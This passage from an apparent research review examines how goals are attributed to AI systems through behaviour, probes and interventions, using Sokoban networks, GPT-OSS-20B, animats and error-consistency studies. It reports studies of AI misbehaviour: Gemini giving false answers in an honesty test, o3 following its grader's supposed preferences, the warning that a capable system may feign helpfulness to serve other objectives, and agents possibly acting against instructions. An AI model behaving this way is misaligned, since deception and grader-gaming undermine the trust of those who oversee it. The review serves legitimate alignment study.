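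Accurate prediction does not settle every dispute about goals. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a goal belongs to a system only if its standard of success comes from the system itself. Two descriptions of a system could predict its behaviour equally well but give different sources for that standard.

### When beliefs are uncertain too

Attributing a goal to a mouse is easier than attributing one to a language model because observers can usually tell what the mouse has seen and smelled. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two helps to work out the third. With animals, observers can assume familiar drives, such as hunger and fear, and infer beliefs from actions. With language models, both beliefs and desires are uncertain, so the same action fits many combinations of the two.

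When a model states something false, it may know the truth and want to mislead the user, it may think the user wants a story and be telling one, or it may believe what it says and be trying to be honest.

Smith and colleagues found cases that are hard to classify in this way. In a test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President then asked it about a possible security breach. The model gave a false answer, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When told it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity. In another experiment, Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt may really have changed what the model believed about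 itself.

An animal's actions can show that its signal was false, but a chatbot's only actions are usually more text. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has a similar problem, because any fixed policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools or write code, since their actions can contradict what they say.

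Another approach is to change a model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did when they trained copies of o3 on documents about what its grader rewarded. This resembles the experiment with the mouse on the ice, because the researchers changed what an action would lead to and checked whether the model acted differently. But they had to assume the documents had changed the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues cite research in which such training sometimes failed, especially when the new belief was implausible.

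Real-world actions can be ambiguous too. In one incident a developer reported in 2026, it was unclear from the available evidence whether AI agents had pursued their task too persistently or had an aim contrary to their instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with other objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives.

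## Attributing goals from internal states

Behaviour alone can leave a system's goal uncertain, but researchers can also record every number a neural network computes. If a network stores the outcome it is working towards and uses this to choose its actions, that information must be somewhere in the record.

### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its *activation*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. For the lamp robot, they could record the activations in many situations, label each record with the direction of the lamp, and train a probe on most of the records. If the probe gives the right direction for the remaining records, the activations contain information about the lamp's direction. A *linear* probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations,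 so it can do little of the work of finding the direction itself.

A network can contain information that it does not use. The lamp-world network that received only the number of the current move is an example. On ordinary runs the robot is always in the same place at move three, so a probe could give the robot's position perfectly. But the network does not use that position, and if someone started the robot one position to the side, the probe would still give the robot's usual position.

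An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. Researchers change the activations so that the probe's output changes, for example to "lamp on the left", and check whether the robot turns left. They also try random changes of the same size, because any large change can disrupt behaviour.

A successful edit may change information that the network goes on to compute with, or it may only push the network towards a certain output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers trained language models with seven billion weights to write down a running state while working through a series of operations. They then changed the internal representation of one state and left the written text alone. Suppose the text says 4 and the edit changes the internal value to 7. A model that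 computes from the edited value writes 9 if the next operation is to add 2, and 14 if it is to double. An edit that only favoured the answer 9 would not make the model write 14 when the operation is to double. The models' continuations followed the edited state under different operations, but the researchers warn that other edits that change behaviour may not work this way.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

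The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Several groups have studied a network design called DRC, which learns the game by reinforcement learning. In the usual version, finishing a level earns 10 points, placing a box on a target earns 1, and each move loses 0.1. The training is model-free, so the network is given no model of what moves do. However, it repeats its internal computation three times before each move, and its memory has the same grid layout as the board.

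In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They studied a network that plays a box-pushing game. For every square on the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they examined, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and changed when they were found to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

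Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent of cases.

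Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels and more precise edits in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their results show how much prediction and use can differ. The prediction score in the table has a maximum of 100 and reflects both misses and false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
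| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player's next step | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing the network along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Some edits to box pushes failed because they would have trapped a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions, the success rate for box edits rose to 82.5 per cent.

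The player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move lowered the score. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other runs. Forcing the player to pause six times at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to circle to get more time to plan.

In the later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did not use probes but directly inspected the 96 channels of the network's memory, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 channels store routes. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box or the player will leave that square to the right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the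 other 37 channels. Editing the channels for the player's moves redirected the player in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe, even on the more generous count. According to the study, the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

Some connections between channels extend a route by one square in its current direction, and others add a turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had therefore learned part of a model of the game, though its training did not supply one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of this design.

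The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ slightly from the reward. Each move reduces the reward, but the strength of a stored route does not fall with its length. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose a longer one. Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as search. A strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition seems to require generating several plans and comparing their values, and the 2024 study had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. Competition between partial routes satisfies only a looser reading.

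*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". A thermostat stores its target, since turning the dial changes the temperature to which the room returns, but it doesn't stabilise that target, because nothing in the device turns the dial back. The ball in a bowl doesn't store a target at all, since it has nothing that corresponds to a dial.

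Experiments on a network that plays Sokoban give mixed results on these criteria. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it, so the network repairs its plans. But edits meant to change the next target rarely worked. The evidence that the network stores and uses routes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stores a goal someone could change separately. Still, the network marks target positions mainly in channels that do not hold routes, so it keeps ends and means more separate than a Q-learning table does.

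### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues used behavioural tests, probes and interventions to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid showing its position, the goal and the walls. It reasoned briefly and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

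The model made the best possible move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7 per cent on the largest and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right.

In one variant, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. In a third variant, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key. The model picked up this key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key.

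The network in Langosco and colleagues' game also went after unneeded keys, but in that game keys had helped it earn reward during training. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned a general association between keys and progress, for example from games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys open doors. The model seems unlikely to have had a full, separate goal of collecting keys, because it ignored the useless key in most runs without a door.

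For the probes, the researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. Each probe classified every square as the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent of squares on grids of side 11, but a small neural network reached 75.7 per cent, so the model does not seem to store the map in a simple form. Across grid sizes, the probe correctly labelled 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best estimates of where the model and the goal were averaged less than two squares from the true positions, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls.

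After the model reasoned, the probes' overall accuracy for the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while their accuracy for the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The probes predicted longer plans less accurately. Before reasoning, they predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of runs, far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing but still low. For plans of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning gave better predictions than those from after it. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing the next action.

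They also used the decoded maps to test whether bad moves came from bad information. Someone who walks into a dead end while following a faulty map is still trying to reach the destination. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This is weak evidence that the model often pursued the goal with a mistaken picture of the grid, because with four possible moves, some matches would occur by chance. About 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent for the decoded map, so the probes missed or distorted some of the information that guided the model.

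Interventions gave less support. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, both for the text of the grid and just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does not reveal where the model represents its goal.

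*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. A probe predicted quite well how firmly a model had settled on an action, but deliberate edits at the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as random edits. According to the paper, this does not prove the information irrelevant, since other kinds of edit might work. In both studies, researchers could read information relevant to a goal but could not change it precisely enough to show how the model used it.

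### Two evolved networks

Artificial evolution can produce networks small enough to understand completely. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures called animats, which live in a grid where blocks fall one at a time. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness is the number of blocks it handles correctly. Its network has two sensors, two motor units and up to four hidden units, and every unit is either on or off. Fifty separate populations evolved by selection and mutation for 60,000 generations each, and thirteen of them produced animats with perfect fitness.

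The rules for these few units are enough to predict everything such an animat does, but "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" also describes its behaviour perfectly. Albantakis asks whether this description corresponds to anything in the network. One way to check is to measure how much information the network's internal states carry about the blocks beyond what the sensors show. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden units reached only about 0.6 bits, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They could apparently succeed with very little stored information about their world, so perfect performance is poor evidence that a network represents a goal.

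Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats. One has a *feedforward* network, in which signals travel only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two hidden units also send signals to each other, which makes part of the network *integrated*.

Albantakis uses *integrated information theory* to attribute autonomy only to the integrated part. The theory measures, across every possible state of a system, how much each part constrains what the other parts were doing a moment earlier and will do a moment later. Φ (phi) is the amount of this constraint that is lost when the system is divided in the least damaging way. A feedforward network, which Albantakis calls "a cascade of switches", has a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. The two connected units have a positive Φ, so on this theory they form a single entity with its own boundary.

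Integrated information theory is best known as a theory of consciousness, and it is contested. Readers who reject it have no reason to think that one animat is autonomous and the other is not. Albantakis also accepts that a feedforward network with enough units could in principle do any task, so the difference need not affect behaviour, though it may have practical effects when resources are limited. In a harder version of the task, which required more memory, evolution produced more integrated networks.

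According to Albantakis, even the integrated animat does not have goals of its own. Albantakis treats autonomy as necessary for having goals and leaves open what else is required. This account also conflicts with those that rely on a system's history. The two animats came from the same kind of selection for the same task, so a history of selection gives no reason to treat them differently.

### Training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness

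Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for signs of goal-directedness in general instead of a particular goal. They needed examples to train a classifier, and generated policies in three ways, from least to most goal-directed:

- Pick a policy at random.
- Pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it.
- Do the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives reward in only a few situations, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

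They define a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two of these methods:

goal-directedness = probability of the policy under the more goal-directed method ÷ its probability under the less goal-directed method

In practice, a classifier estimates which method a policy came from. If both methods supplied equal numbers of examples and the classifier gives the more goal-directed method a probability of 0.8, the result is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

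Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten situations and four actions each. They calculated optimal policies for half of the worlds and used random policies for the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same situation indefinitely, which optimal policies tended not to do. Another clue was how many other situations the policy could reach.

Xu and Rivera then adapted the method to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, calculating the loss from every token for some copies, from ten random tokens for others and from one token for the rest. They then trained a classifier to use the copies' activations to distinguish those with sparse loss from those with dense loss. When they tested it on copies trained on a different set of problems, it still ranked the three kinds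 correctly by how sparse their loss was.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that this treats sparsity as goal-directedness. The classifier's labels come from how the researchers trained each model, so its success shows that training leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. In choosing those labels, the researchers assumed that the trace has something to do with goals. That assumption is fairly plausible for the small worlds, where a policy often has to take several steps to reach a sparse reward, but much less so for the language models. Calculating the loss from one random token gives a model fewer tokens to learn from, but does not train it to choose tokens for their later effects. Xu and Rivera describe their definition as preliminary and acknowledge that they had no independent way to check it.

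Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals at all, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. It did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted data points into classes, which many accounts would not count as having a goal, and most other studies probe activations instead of raw weights. The Sokoban results are also evidence against the strongest version of the objection, since five separately trained networks developed similar route channels, although all five had the same design.

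A second objection, harder for any internal method to answer, is that what a system is looking for can depend partly on its surroundings. A mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only "something yellow", so a perfect reading of its brain would not settle whether the goal was cheese. Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors raise the same problem. A probe might find a representation of "red thing", but researchers would still need to know what was red in training and what else is red after release.

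### Consistent and inconsistent failure

If a network stores a wrong goal and acts on it, its failures should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used similar formulas for multiple-choice questions and computer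 code.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions need longer reasoning, but the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

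As the Qwen3 models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but became less consistent or stayed about the same on the hardest ones. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, so less consistent errors do not mean that the models became less reliable overall.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep to a good path over many steps. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced variance without affecting bias, but a system acting in the world often cannot use this method because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

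Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is limited because every task they used to measure bias had a clear correct answer, and they believed the training objectives for such tasks had no serious flaws. They say that when developers specify an objective badly, consistent error toward that objective could come to dominate. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues were closer to this case, and the late version of the model followed its grader's supposed preferences quite systematically.

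Bias can also arise without a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question may have learned a false fact. A system with a stable goal but unreliable skills would show a lot of variance. The results are evidence against the idea that greater ability automatically brings consistency, but they don't show whether the models had stable goals.

### What researchers have found in each kind of system

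| Training | System | What researchers found inside | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Sokoban networks | Routes for boxes and player, positions of targets | New routes changed behaviour; edits to the next target rarely did |
| Genetic algorithm | Animats | Feedback between units in 6 of the 13 perfect animats | Used to measure integration, not to look for a goal |
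| Gradient descent on labelled examples | Language models trained to write a running state | The current state | The models continued from the edited state |
| Several stages | GPT-OSS-20B | A blurred map, the approximate goal position, the next moves | No effect when researchers changed a single layer |

The Sokoban networks provide the strongest evidence, but reinforcement learning may not be the main reason, because the networks' repeated computation and grid-shaped memory suit planning on a board. The animats had at most eight units and a task that required little memory, so they provide almost no evidence of what a genetic algorithm could produce in a larger network. The models that wrote a running state used stored information in later steps, but it represented a state of the calculation, not an outcome to bring about.

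These experiments don't show which stage of GPT-OSS-20B's training produced the map or the attraction to keys. Probing the model before and after its reinforcement learning could help. Bush and colleagues similarly probed saved versions of their network throughout training, and found that its plans became readable at about the point when extra time began to improve its play.

None of these studies trains one design by all three methods and then applies the same probes and interventions to each result. Meeden's robot controllers show that such a comparison is possible for two methods on a small scale. The language models that Hoy and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy and with GRPO would be good candidates for a larger comparison, since they reached similar accuracy with very different weights.
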